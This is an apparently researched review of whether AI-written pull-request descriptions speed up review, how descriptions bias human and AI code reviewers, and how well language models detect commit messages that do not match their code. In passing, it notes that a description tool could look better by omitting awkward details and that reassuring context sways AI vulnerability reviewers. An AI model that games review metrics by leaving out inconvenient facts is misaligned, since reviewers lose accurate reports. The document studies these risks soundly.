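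People who worked on the software are better placed to judge its release notes. Moreno and colleagues asked four of the original developers of a school communication system to check the note ARENA generated for it. All four strongly agreed that everything in the note was correct, although one said she hadn't known about some of the changes.

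## Do AI-written pull-request descriptions speed up review or raise merge rates?

AI-written pull-request (PR) descriptions may speed up review and raise merge rates, but no study has shown this convincingly. In the first large study, PRs with descriptions partly written by GPT-4 closed sooner and merged more often than others from the same projects. The true effects are probably smaller than the published figures suggest, and developers chose when to use the tool. More recent studies of coding agents mostly show how much projects and developers differ in handling the agents' PRs. A fast merge is also weak evidence of an accurate description, because reviewers finish sooner when they see nothing to question, even if the description is wrong.

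### Copilot for PRs in 2023

In March 2023, GitHub began a limited trial of Copilot for Pull Requests. An author typed a tag such as `copilot:summary` into the description, and the tool replaced the tag with text written by GPT-4. Other tags produced a detailed list of changes or a poem. In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024) collected 18,256 pull requests that used the tool and 54,188 that didn't, all from the same 146 projects during the tool's first five months.

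Among PRs that had closed, 89% of those with generated text had merged, compared with 76% of the others. Xiao and colleagues used a method called entropy balancing to weight the PRs in the comparison group so that the two groups had similar averages on 17 characteristics, including the size of the change, the author's experience and the project's popularity. After this adjustment, they estimated that the tool reduced review time by 19.3 hours and made PRs 1.57 times more likely to merge.

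The 1.57 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 76% of PRs already merge, a probability 1.57 times as high would be about 120%, which is impossible. The odds of merging in the comparison group were 38,639 to 12,056, or about 3.2 to 1. Multiplying by 1.57 gives about 5 to 1, which is a probability of

5.03 / (1 + 5.03) ≈ 83%

A PR with generated text would therefore be about 1.09 times as likely to merge, a gain of seven percentage points. These figures are rough because they use the comparison group's merge rate before weighting. The raw gap was nearly 13 points, so the adjustment removed almost half of it. Adjusting for differences that the researchers couldn't measure might remove more.

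The 19.3-hour reduction is an average, and a typical PR could not have sped up that much. The median review time was 16.09 hours without generated text and 12.17 hours with it, a difference of about four hours. The medians are unadjusted, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but a few very slow PRs can also dominate an average. If nine PRs close after 12 hours and a tenth after 400, cutting 193 hours from the tenth reduces the average by 19.3 hours and leaves the median unchanged.

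"Review time" here means the total time from a pull request's opening to its closing, including nights, weekends and time the author spends on revisions, so a reviewer may have spent only ten minutes of it reading.

### What the adjustment could not fix

The PRs with generated text were slightly larger than the others, with a median of 44 changed lines compared with 41. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, since renaming a variable on 60 lines of the online shop's code takes little thought to review, while removing the retry changes only a few lines and could lose orders. If developers tended to use Copilot on routine changes, those PRs would have merged quickly anyway. Developers may also have used it more on finished work than on experiments they expected to abandon, which would have raised the merge rate of PRs with generated text.

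Some of the 17 characteristics, such as the number of comments, create a different problem because the generated description could have affected them. If a good summary answers a question that a reviewer would otherwise have asked, it saves a comment and some time. Comparing that PR with others that also had few comments hides part of the benefit.

Description length also complicates the comparison. The median was 1,825 characters for descriptions with generated text and 343 for those without. The researchers adjusted for length, so their estimate compares PRs with generated text to PRs with similarly long descriptions of another kind. In their model, each additional 1,000 characters was associated with about 2.6 more hours of review time, so a project that replaces short human descriptions with long generated ones might see a different result.

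### How authors edited the generated text

Xiao and colleagues also examined 311 PRs in which someone had edited Copilot's text. These were less than 2% of the closed PRs with generated text. The real share may be higher, because the researchers excluded PRs whose authors had asked Copilot for a new version.

| Edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Deleted part of the text | 22.9% |
| Reworded it | 20.8% |
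| Removed a whole summary, list or poem | 17.4% |
| Replaced it with their own text | 14.7% |
| Rearranged it or switched to another kind of generated text | 12.3% |
| Added missing changes or context | 6.0% |

The remaining 5.8% were not edits of this kind. Many of the others were unrelated to accuracy. For example, nearly half of the removals in the third row were poems.

Some edits did correct apparent errors. One developer changed the name of a setting from `BASIC_METADATA_OVERRIDE_KEYS` to `BASIC_METADATA_KEYS`. Another crossed out the entire summary and wrote, "Nope, you didn't get it this time". A third changed "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions", which matters to anyone who later checks whether the program still needs those methods.

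Authors also supplied information that the diff would not contain. They linked to an issue or other related material in 136 descriptions, stated the PR's purpose in 77 and gave information about testing in 55. The low rate of edits could mean that most of the generated text was good enough, or that most authors didn't check it closely.

### What developers value and what predicts merging

Pirouzkhah and colleagues reviewed 22 guides and identified eight recommended elements of a PR description: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, links to issues, an explanation of tests, the type of feedback wanted, a suggested order for reading the files, and screenshots. They then used a language model to look for these elements in about 80,000 PRs from 156 projects. They excluded PRs that only the author had reviewed. The data end in 2019, so people presumably wrote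 nearly all of the descriptions.

They also surveyed developers and received 57 valid responses out of 64. In the survey, 60% of developers called descriptions very or extremely important. However, the elements they valued most were not the best predictors of merging:

| Element | Share of PRs | Odds ratio for merging | How often developers found it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 54.5% | 1.01 | Most often |
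| Link to an issue | 45.2% | 1.09 | Most often |
| Explanation of the code | 55.4% | 1.21 | Moderately often |
| Explanation of tests | 13.7% (of PRs with tests) | 1.01 | Moderately often |
| Type of feedback wanted | 16.2% | 1.72 | Least often |
| Order for reading files | 6.1% | 0.35 | Least often |

Only the ratios for feedback and code explanations were statistically significant both before and after adjusting for other factors. The low figure for reading order could be due to chance.

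PRs that asked for a particular type of feedback were more likely to be merged, but they also took longer and attracted more comments. The requests may not have caused these differences. Authors made them more often in large PRs, and those who ask may also be more willing to keep revising until a reviewer is satisfied.

Developers also considered the reason for a change one of the most valuable elements, but Pirouzkhah and colleagues had to leave it out of the PR analysis because the language model was right only 30% of the time when it reported that a description gave a reason. The study therefore can't show whether giving a reason helps a PR merge.

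All six elements together explained only about 0.6% of the variation in whether PRs merged. Adding differences between projects raised this to 23%, so a project's habits mattered much more than what a description contained. An author's reputation may matter too. Developers who had submitted more PRs were less likely to write a description, perhaps because their colleagues already trusted them. A trusted developer's PR with no description might merge faster than a newcomer's PR with a careful one.

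Two studies of AIDev, which includes PRs by both agents and people, seem to disagree about how well descriptions predict merging. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found that the lengths of the description and title were more useful for predicting a merge than most measures of the diff's size. But the study's best model scored 0.958 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while guessing "merged" every time scored 0.957. The model ranked PRs better than chance, but only moderately well. Length may also have helped the model by revealing which agent wrote the PR.

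Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that features of the description contributed less than 1% of their models' explanatory power. Their models also included data on who submitted each PR and what happened during review, while Pansuriya and colleagues used only information available when the PR opened. Neither team measured whether the descriptions were true.

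### Merged in about a minute

Coding agents have distinct styles of description and very different merge rates. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 PRs by five agents:

| Agent | Typical style | Merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
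| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Standardized titles | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code examples | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests with more structured descriptions were reviewed faster, but they caution that those changes may have been easier. Codex was the only agent that used many headings and lists, so the finding largely compares Codex with the other agents. Codex also tended to make smaller changes with fewer commits.

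Its median of 0.02 hours is about 72 seconds, which leaves little time for review. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, people took a median of about 13 minutes to review roughly 100 changed lines, or about nine lines in 72 seconds. That might be enough for the shop's original diff, but not for one that also renamed a variable in twenty files.

However, the developer may have read the code before opening the PR. Timing also starts at different stages for different agents. Copilot opens a PR before it writes any code, so its 13 hours include the time it spends working, whereas a developer can have Codex finish the code first. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, has the same problem because its time from opening a PR to first approval includes implementation work.

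Yoshioka and colleagues found that the person who opened the PR also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent-written PRs and 57.6% of merged human ones. They calculated that the odds of merging were 5,419 times higher for an agent-written PR when the submitter and the person merging it were the same. That ratio is probably an artifact, because an unmerged PR may have nobody to compare with the submitter. The high rate of self-merging still matters, because a developer who gives an agent a task and merges the result already knows the PR's purpose and may not need the description.

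*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that, in projects with both agent-written and human PRs, 57.6% of the agent-written PRs with any recorded review had only AI agents as reviewers. The speed of those reviews can't show whether a description helped a human reader.

### Slower merges, more review

Newer data suggest that very fast merges were partly a feature of agents' early months. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed PRs in 2,860 GitHub projects until February 2026:

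| | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, agent-written PRs | About 20 minutes | 2–3 hours |
| Median time to merge, human PRs | About 5 hours | About 8 hours |
| Merged agent-written PRs with no human review | Over 50% | About 12% |

By early 2026, about 14% of human-written PRs received no human review, and the share for agent-written PRs was slightly lower. Agent-written PRs merged more slowly as review became more common, so at least some of their early speed probably came from skipping review.

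The reviewer was often the person who had launched the agent. Over the whole period, an average of 40.1% of a project's merged agent-written PRs involved no human other than that person, compared with 21.5% of human PRs that involved only their author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this person could count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Independent review is more common for agent-written PRs than for human PRs if this person counts as a reviewer, and less common if they count as an author.

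How much review a PR received also depended on the task. In projects that merged some PRs without review, 69% of agent-written test PRs received no review, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. An agent that mainly writes tests could therefore get its PRs merged faster than one that mainly fixes bugs, even if their descriptions were equally good.

The pattern can also differ inside a company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a firm that had told its developers to double their output. After adjustment for author, month and size of the change, PRs labelled as AI-written merged at the same rate as others but took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

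### Longer descriptions and laxer reviews

Comparing a project before and after it adopts AI can be misleading, because reviewing habits may be changing everywhere. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, therefore compared 669 developers in 103 repositories that adopted agents with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. Suppose the median review at projects with agents falls from ten hours to seven, while the median elsewhere falls from ten to seven and a half. Agents would appear to save three hours in a before-and-after comparison, but the difference-in-differences estimate would be half an hour.

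PR descriptions grew by 76.8% after developers began working with agents, the only large effect that Awan attributes to adoption. Reviews also became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories without agents. Without that comparison group, longer descriptions could easily have appeared to speed up reviews.

Awan interprets the longer descriptions as a sign that developers are documenting more. Some of the extra text may instead come from AI tools, since several agents submit PRs through a developer's own account. Longer descriptions also aren't necessarily more accurate.

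### When an accurate description slows a review

Suppose the shop's developer opens a PR that raises the order-request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and removes the retry. If the description mentions only the timeout, the reviewer glances at the diff, sees the new number and merges the change within a minute. If the description also mentions the retry, the reviewer asks what will happen when a request gets lost, they discuss it for a day, and the developer withdraws the PR. The accurate description leads to a longer review, more comments and no merge.

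An accurate description can also save time. If it explains that retries were overloading the server, the reviewer may not need to ask about them. Time to merge doesn't show whether a review was quick because the description answered the reviewer's questions or because it gave no reason to ask any. Gong and colleagues found that PRs whose descriptions didn't match the code merged less often, but abandoned drafts may account for much of that gap.

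A randomized trial could separate the effect of a generated description from the effect of the author's decision to generate one. Google ran such a trial in July 2023 for AutoCommenter, a tool that posts automated comments during code review. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), the company randomly gave the tool to about half of its developers and detected no significant change in how long reviews took or how much time developers actively spent on them. There seems to be no published trial on that scale for generated PR descriptions. Such a trial would also need to check the descriptions against their diffs, because a tool could otherwise get better results by leaving out awkward details.

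## Does the description change what a reviewer finds in the code?

The description probably does change what a reviewer finds, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving reviewers the same diff with different descriptions and counting the defects they found. Pirouzkhah and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that nobody had systematically investigated the role of PR descriptions, and their study measured merges, delays and comments, not defects. There is indirect evidence from experiments with other cues, such as review comments, file order and difficulty ratings, which can change where reviewers look and how they judge code. There is less evidence that pointing reviewers to one problem makes them miss others.

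### Three ways a description could mislead

Suppose a reviewer reads "This only raises the timeout" and then opens the online shop's diff, which also deletes the retry. Psychologists have described three effects that could affect whether the reviewer notices the deletion.

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay too close to a first judgement. In a classic experiment, people who had seen the number 65 on a wheel of fortune estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25%. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) notes that the term now also covers fixating on initial information other than numbers. A reviewer who first reads the description "small, safe change" might notice that the code deletes a retry but underestimate the risk.

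**Priming** means that a cue brings something to mind and directs attention to it. A reviewer primed to think about timeouts might examine the new number closely and even ask whether other requests need the same limit, but overlook the deleted lines.

*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes **confirmation bias** as the tendency to seek and interpret information in a way that supports an existing belief. The reviewer might check that the timeout went from 30 to 60, conclude that the description was right, and assume the deleted lines were tidying up.

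The description could also have the opposite effect on a sceptical reviewer. The word "only" gives the reviewer a claim to test, because a single unrelated change would disprove it.

### The closest experiment

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied reviewers who started from an AI-written review instead of a description. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a ChatGPT review that the developer could edit, and a third from a complete review that the researchers had prepared and presented as automated.

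| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Average number of problems reported, planted or not | Different lines with comments, across 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as people working alone did, they would have reached

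0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

The developers found only 50% of the planted problems, so they seem to have searched less thoroughly than they would have on their own. The calculation is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and ignores the possibility that ChatGPT and people tend to find the same easy problems. But Tufano and colleagues also observed that developers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed to and found hardly any other planted problems. For example, ChatGPT missed a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

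Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but developers who had help were more likely to comment on the same lines as one another. A second reviewer who starts from the same text may therefore add less than one who starts without it.

Overall, the adjusted odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the data are compatible with anything from the review halving the odds to doubling them. A description may also have a weaker effect than a review, because it mainly explains what the change is for, while a list of faults can suggest that someone has already done part of the searching.

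Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after human reviewers have submitted their own comments. Developers may not like that order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

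### Does pointing at one bug hide another?

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an earlier reviewer's comment primes the next reviewer. They expected a comment about one type of bug to help people find more bugs of that type but distract them from other types. Each of the 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes, with or without such a comment.

In the first change, the comment pointed out that a function would fail if it received an empty value (a null) as input. Reviewers rarely check for this, because they assume that the code calling the function has done so. The change contained a second bug of the same type and one unrelated bug:

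| Bug | Found with the comment | Found without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Second bug of the same type | 13 of 21 people | 2 of 17 people |
| Unrelated bug | 14 of 21 people | 14 of 17 people |

The comment clearly helped people find the second bug. With the comment, 67% of people found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.275). In the second change, the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it had no detectable effect on either of the remaining bugs.

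Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and don't distract reviewers. Their evidence is strong for the first claim but weaker for the second. For the unrelated bug in the first change, the 95% interval for the odds of finding it runs from 91% lower to twice as high, so the experiment could have missed a serious distraction.

Readers who see a comment about a bug also learn that the code has faults. A description such as "This only raises the timeout" suggests that there is little to find, and no participant in this experiment saw a reassuring message like that.

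### Where reviewers look

Code-review tools usually list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 PRs from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the amount of changed code and the number of people commenting.

They then had 106 people review a change to five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files swapped. One defect was a corner case in which a program gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although its documentation specified 10%. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost.

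| Defect | Found in the first file | Found in the last file | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues report the first difference, a drop from 61% to 36%, as 64% lower odds. The second difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance. Participants also had the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last.

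Nearly three-quarters of the participants said the position of the corner-case defect had not affected whether they found it, and slightly more said the same about the missing `break`. So asking reviewers whether a description influenced them would be a poor way to find out.

A description can change the order in which reviewers read files. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding by Bouraffa and colleagues that 44.6% of reviewers didn't follow alphabetical order, often because they started with large diffs, tests or files connected to the PR description. If the description of the shop's tangled commit mentions only the renamed variable, it gives the reviewer no reason to start with the file containing the deleted retry, which might be near the end of the list.

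Eye tracking can show whether people read the text. In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues recruited 42 programmers from a university course and analysed the gaze of 20 as they judged a mock PR and its author's profile. On average, these 20 spent 57% of their viewing time on code, 32% on technical information such as past contributions, and 10% on social information such as the author's picture. All 20 looked at the PR's title. Based on the published percentages, it took up about 5% of their viewing time, ranging from under 1% to 18%.

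The mock PR had a title and a commit message but apparently lacked a longer description. Reviewers spent only a small share of their viewing time on the title, but it could still have influenced them, because a reviewer can read "This only raises the timeout" in two seconds and remember it for the rest of the review. Ford and colleagues also caution that looking at something doesn't prove it affected the decision. In a student thesis, Rasgorshek (2024) found that the title was among the most looked-at parts of a PR, along with the comments and the number of added lines.

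Labels can also change which parts of the code reviewers focus on. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), participants paid more attention to the relevant code and tests when a patch had a high-priority label, and more attention to the relevant methods when a label attributed the patch to a senior developer. For bug reports, the author's seniority made no significant difference. Paying more attention to a line doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find the defect in it.

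### Changing the judgement but not the code

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from ratings of code difficulty. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022), 206 students and 50 professionals rated how hard a piece of code was to understand. Some first read that an expert system had rated its difficulty 3 out of 10, others read that the rating was 8, and the rest saw no rating. Those who read 8 rated the code as harder than the others did, and professionals were as susceptible as students.

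*The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), an earlier experiment with 43 students, showed a made-up score beside the code instead. The two groups' average ratings differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect.

These participants weren't necessarily irrational, since someone who believes an expert system is reliable has good reason to take its rating into account. Wyrich and colleagues also told everyone the code had no bugs, so the study didn't test whether they could find any. A description that calls a change simple might make it feel simpler without stopping the reviewer from noticing the deleted retry.

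Information about the author can also affect whether reviewers accept identical code. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to reject the same PR when the researchers attributed it to a woman or an automated program rather than to a man.

Telling people who wrote a patch may have less effect after they have studied the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 125 people, mostly students, to choose between two patches, both written by language models. They then falsely told participants that a person had written one of them. Some people switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information. Reviewers usually see the PR description before the code, so this result may understate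 its influence.

People can also abandon a first impression completely. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial in which 108 researchers reviewed a fake scientific paper. One group saw a full animated graph from the start. The other group first saw a frozen version, which made the paper's results look much weaker than they were. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the organizers blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

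The frozen graph lowered the first group's initial scores for how well the paper evaluated its method. After revision, the scores showed no sign of anchoring. If one overall score was drawn at random from each group, either was equally likely to be higher (a probability of 0.50, counting ties as half). A small effect could have gone undetected, but the trial's best estimate was no effect.

However, its reviewers were revising their own scores, and somebody had told them exactly what was wrong. A reviewer misled by a description may well recover if a colleague comments "This also removes the retry", but without that comment the reviewer has to find the mistake alone. General warnings might not be enough, since *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports that an initial figure of two months strongly affected developers despite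 warnings.

### When a description helps

A good description could direct reviewers' attention to the right place, and the same experiments give some support for this. The comment in Spadini and colleagues' experiment raised the share of people who found the second bug from 12% to 62%. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received a complete review kept nearly all of its points. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that authors use the description to tell reviewers where to start when some parts of a change are harder than others.

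More detailed guidance can also change how people read code. In *GazePrinter* (2026), novices exploring an unfamiliar codebase could see where experts had looked. They read the files in a different order from novices without this help (d = 0.773, a medium-to-large effect) and divided their attention more like the experts. Jetzen and colleagues built a prototype that walks reviewers through the author's explanation of each change before the review begins. In early tests with only three participants, nobody skipped a change. The researchers noted that the guide might bias reviewers' comments, but they didn't measure bias or count defects.

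The case for accurate descriptions is therefore fairly good, but it depends on the author knowing which parts of the change need attention. If a tool missed the deleted retry, its description can't point the reviewer to it, and a reviewer who follows that description may start somewhere else. Most reviewers would probably see the deletion anyway in the shop's original short diff, but the description could matter much more in the tangled commit.

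Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers the same diff with no description, an accurate one, one that doesn't mention the retry, or one that says "only", and counting how many people in each group notice the deletion. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough reviewers. If 60% noticed the deletion without a description, an experiment would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. None of the human experiments above had groups that large.

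### Do AI reviewers react in the same way?

AI reviewers often receive the description along with the code. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the review tools PR-Agent and CodeRabbit both give a model the PR's title and description. To test how much such context affects verdicts, the researchers had eight models look for security vulnerabilities in code in three programming languages. They kept the code the same and made the surrounding information either reassuring or alarming.

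| Information that varied | Average effect on the models' verdicts |
|---|---|
| Framing of the task | 33.2% |
| Result of an earlier analysis (anchoring) | 23.5% |
| Reputation of the code's author | 18.4% |

All eight models were susceptible, but reassuring information about the author or an earlier analysis made some of them more likely to flag code as vulnerable. Alarming information increased correct warnings and false alarms by nearly the same amount, so the models got no better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. Models that changed their verdict to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the flaw. The effects were generally 1.3 to 2 times as large for vulnerabilities that can be detected only by understanding what the code does as for those with a recognizable pattern.

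Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a much smaller effect in their code-review tasks. They asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. Seven gave lower grades when they saw the earlier score, by up to 0.71 standard deviations. For code review, the average drop was only 0.047 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

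That result covers only five texts, and the models graded written reviews of code, not the code. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may react differently. Neither study varied a PR description, but a team could measure its effect on an AI reviewer fairly cheaply by running the same model on each diff several times with the description and several times without it. A human reviewer who has read the description can't then review the diff as if they hadn't.

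## Can software detect a description that does not match the code?

Software can detect many mismatches between a description and its code, but when few descriptions are wrong, most of its alarms will be false. In the first benchmark built for this task, language models caught an average of 64% of deliberately corrupted commit messages and wrongly flagged 14% of true ones. At those rates, if 2% of messages were wrong, about one alarm in 12 would be correct. A checker with access to an agent's session log as well has done much better, and a short script can catch a few kinds of error with very little computation.

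### How the benchmark works

Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark, CodeFuse-CommitEval, from 50,000 commits to Apache projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the messages in the seven ways described earlier, such as naming the wrong file, adding a feature or changing the stated purpose. Some of these changes only work on certain messages. For example, Claude could only replace a file name if the message contained one. When several changes were suitable, Claude chose the one it had used least.

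Some rewritten messages were still true, and some of the developers' messages may have been false to begin with. The researchers therefore filtered both sets in two steps:

1. Claude read each diff and wrote its own message.
2. Claude compared its message with the others. A developer's message stayed in the benchmark only if it meant the same as Claude's. A corrupted message stayed only if Claude's message agreed with the developer's and disagreed with the corrupted one.

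This left 32,160 true messages (64% of the originals) and 19,967 corrupted ones (40%). The researchers read 700 of the corrupted messages and found only six still accurate, so the labels are reliable.

However, the filter probably made the test easier than real use. It removed corruptions that Claude couldn't tell from the truth. It also removed true messages that Claude couldn't have written from the diff, such as one that gives a reason from a conversation. A checker in a real project would encounter both. The diffs are also small, averaging 36 lines.

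Six models then judged whether each message matched its diff. The researchers gave them only the changed lines and took the majority verdict from five attempts.

| Model | Corrupted messages caught | True messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 85.1% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 59.8% | 15.4% |
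| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Average | 63.8% | 14.1% |

The table swaps the paper's recall and specificity labels because the paper seems to have them reversed. Zhang and colleagues report an average recall (the share of corrupted messages caught) of 85.95% and an average specificity (the share of true messages accepted) of 63.8%. They conclude that models are better at detecting false messages than at recognizing true ones. But combining the paper's detection rates for DeepSeek across all types of corruption gives 73.05%, which the paper lists as DeepSeek's specificity. The published accuracy figures also add up only if the labels are swapped. All six models failed on 1,272 of the corrupted messages and only 235 of the true ones, which is also consistent with a swap.

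### Why most alarms would be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many descriptions are wrong in the first place, which is called the base rate. If w is the share of descriptions that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones caught and f the share of true ones flagged, then the share of alarms that are correct is

w × c / (w × c + (1 − w) × f)

Suppose a project has 1,000 commit messages, of which 20 are wrong. A checker with the average rates would catch 13 of the 20, but it would also flag 138 of the 980 accurate messages. Only 13 of its 151 alarms would be correct.

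| Share of messages that are wrong | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5% (about 1 in 12) |
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 38% (as in the benchmark) | 74% |

Taking the paper's labels at face value lowers the share of correct alarms to 4.6% (one in 22) if 2% of descriptions do not match the code, and to 37% if 20% do not. Either way, a checker that does well on the benchmark could be a nuisance in a project whose descriptions are mostly accurate.

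The benchmark's precision figure hides this problem. Zhang and colleagues report that an average of 80.28% of alarms were correct, but because of the same swap, that figure is the share of accepted messages that were true. The real precision was a little lower, but still high, because more than a third of the benchmark's messages were corrupted. A benchmark needs many false messages to measure how well models catch them, but a typical project probably has a much smaller share.

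An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful, because at a base rate of 2%, a flagged message is about four times as likely to be inaccurate as one picked at random. If each alarm took two minutes to check, a reviewer would spend about five hours on the 151 alarms and find 13 errors, or about 23 minutes per error. That might be worthwhile before a major release, but few teams would do it every day. People who see 11 false alarms for every real one may also start to ignore them all.

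Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more errors. Suppose 2% of messages are wrong. If a checker caught all of them but still flagged 14% of accurate messages, only 13% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the current catch rate, it could flag only 1.3% of accurate messages.

### Which errors get through

False purposes were the hardest corruptions to catch:

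| Corruption | Messages | Caught, average of six models | Caught by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file name | 189 | 73% | 91% |
| Wrong component | 5,242 | 69% | 92% |
| Added feature | 4,140 | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong operation | 6,856 | 66% | 82% |
| Missing part of the change | 176 | 64% | 85% |
| Wrong function name | 381 | 61% | 82% |
| Wrong purpose | 2,983 | 47% | 67% |

This is expected from a model given only the diff, because a diff seldom contradicts a false purpose. A model could flag every stated purpose that the diff doesn't support, but it would also flag many true ones.

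Zhang and colleagues tried three common ways to improve the models' answers: including two worked examples in the prompt, one true message and one false; having the model reason step by step, as a human reviewer might; and including 20 lines of unchanged code around each change. The last column assumes that 2% of messages are wrong.

| Prompt | Corrupted messages caught | True messages flagged | Correct alarms |
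|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.8% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| With two examples | 61.2% | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70.4% | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| With surrounding code | 60.6% | 12.8% | 8.8% |

The overall increase in errors caught with step-by-step reasoning came entirely from Llama, the weakest model. Llama's catch rate rose from 22% to 70%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 12% to 46%. The other five models caught slightly fewer corrupted messages on average than they did without step-by-step reasoning, and their answers were about twice as long.

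With either examples or surrounding code, five of the six models caught fewer corrupted messages but also raised fewer false alarms. This is a good trade when errors are rare. In that case, the best combination was gpt-oss-20B with examples, which caught 75% of corrupted messages and flagged 6% of true ones. If 2% of messages were wrong, about one in five of its alarms would be correct.

One commit to Apache Weex shows both effects. According to its message, the change added a parent to `renderObject`, but the diff added it to `domObject`. Given a plain question, Kimi-K2 flagged the wrong name. It also wrongly reported that the change didn't happen when the object was created, because the line that creates the object was just outside the code it was given. Given the examples, Kimi-K2 classified the wrong name as a difference in terminology and accepted the message. Since a correct alarm can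 come with a false reason, a person who receives one should check the explanation as well as the verdict.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The mix of errors in the benchmark is very different from what people have found in real descriptions. Missing parts of a change make up 0.9% of the corruptions, but Gong and colleagues classified 22% of the faulty agent-written PRs they read as understating the scope of the change. The benchmark contains no placeholder text, which made up another 19% of their cases, and no false reports about testing. Added features are common in both.

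Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones of the same type. Claude made each planted error by changing one thing in a true message, and the filter kept only diffs that Claude could also describe correctly by itself. A natural error often arises because a model misunderstood the change, as when GPT-3.5 placed an edit in the wrong Java method. Whatever in the code misled the writer could also mislead the checker, especially if both are the same model.

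The corrupted messages might also be detectable by their style, since a language model rewrote them and people wrote most of the originals. This probably didn't affect the six models much, because they had no training on the benchmark. But a detector trained on such data could learn to recognize Claude's phrasing instead of false statements, and would then be of little use where all the descriptions are machine-written.

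### Signals from inside the model

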